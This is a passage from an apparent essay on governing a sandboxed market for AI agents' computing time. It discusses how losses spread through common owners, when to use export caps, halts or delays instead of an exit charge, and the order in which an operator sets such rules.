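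Losses can also spread through a common owner. An investment firm might hold $10 million of tokens in the sandbox and $10 million of ordinary shares outside, with $12 million of debt that its lender requires to stay at or below 60 per cent of its assets. If the tokens lose half their value, the firm's assets fall to $15 million and its debt rises to 80 per cent of them. To return to 60 per cent, it must sell $7.5 million of assets and use the proceeds to repay debt. If it sells shares, the crash reaches the stock market without any money passing through the gateway. A charge on exit would make this more likely, because selling tokens to repay dollar debts would cost more than selling shares. Limits on borrowing against sandbox assets would address this more directly.

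### When to add a cap or a halt

A charge cannot contain very large crashes at a rate that ordinary users would accept. If the operator wants the outside price to fall by no more than 1 per cent in a day, it could cap exports at 90,000 hours a day, the amount that would cause that fall at these depths. Small gaps would still close to within the 1 per cent charge. After a 50 per cent crash, closing the gap would require exporting about 439,000 hours, which would take five days under the cap and give the operator time to find and repair a fault. If the cause is lasting, the outside price would still fall by almost 5 per cent, but more slowly.

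The cap should apply to hours, because a limit on money becomes looser when prices fall. At the normal price, 90,000 hours cost about $247,000. If the operator capped incoming money at that amount, traders could buy about 156,000 hours after a 50 per cent crash, and the outside price would fall by 1.7 per cent. A limit on incoming money also doesn't restrict traders who already hold credits. With $100,000 in credits, they could buy about 68,000 of the cheap hours and lower the outside price by 0.8 per cent without using the gateway.

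A daily cap creates a race that the fastest agents will win. The operator could reserve part of the quota for small users or divide it among everyone who applies within the same hour.

A halt is more suitable than a charge when the operator knows that prices inside the sandbox are wrong and expects to fix the fault within hours. If faulty agents are selling computing time too cheaply, the operator should stop computing time from leaving the sandbox and traders' money from entering. It can let people keep cashing out if it holds a dollar for every credit in circulation. It should stop payouts only if some credits may be false, for example because a software error has created millions of extra ones. Owners who expect their money to be trapped will try to withdraw it early, so promising to keep payouts open in all other cases may prevent a rush.

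Tomašev and colleagues suggest responding in stages. The system would first raise costs for unusually fast agents or limit how often they can act, and would pause the whole market only if that failed. Trading would resume after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. A more sensitive trigger is not always safer, so the trigger needs testing. In Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation, a rule froze agents whose deals looked too harmful. The strictest setting produced 65 per cent less total benefit than the next strictest, and a larger share of the remaining deals was harmful (33 per cent instead of 30).

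A short delay on every entry is milder than a halt. If the price of computing time typically moves 5 per cent in a day, it moves about 1 per cent in an hour. An arbitrageur who has to wait an hour for her credits therefore risks losing as much as she would pay under a 1 per cent charge, though she is equally likely to gain. An ordinary customer loses only time, but people who want their agents to start within minutes would have to fund them in advance. Traders can also avoid the delay by keeping a stock of credits.

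### The order of decisions

Choosing the rate first is tempting, but several other decisions determine whether any rate can work.

1. Decide which shocks should stay inside and how far the outside price may fall. If people still disagree after a crash about whether the charge should have stopped it, the aim was too vague.
2. Measure the depth of both markets, and repeat this as the sandbox grows. If the inside depth rises from 10,000 to 45,000 hours, a third of each inside shock reaches the outside market instead of a tenth. Larger outside movements after inside shocks of the same size are a warning.
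3. Look for other crossings and estimate what the cheapest one costs. If large price gaps keep shrinking to well below the charge, traders have found a route that the operator missed, or are keeping balances on both sides.
4. Choose the direction of the charge. A price that stays at one edge of the band for weeks suggests a steady flow that will carry even small shocks across.
5. Set the lowest rate that contains everyday disturbances. The rate is too high if agents with thin margins leave, or if offers to buy and sell become so scarce that ordinary orders move the price much further than before.
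6. Add a cap, a halt or a forfeitable deposit for dangers that the charge cannot handle. A cap that stops trade on normal days is too tight. If conversions surge whenever prices approach the trigger for a halt, the trigger is causing some of the trouble it was meant to prevent.
7. Decide who can change the rules and who keeps the money. If the operator earns its profit from the charge, it may resist changing the rate even when its own measurements show that the charge no longer keeps the two prices apart.
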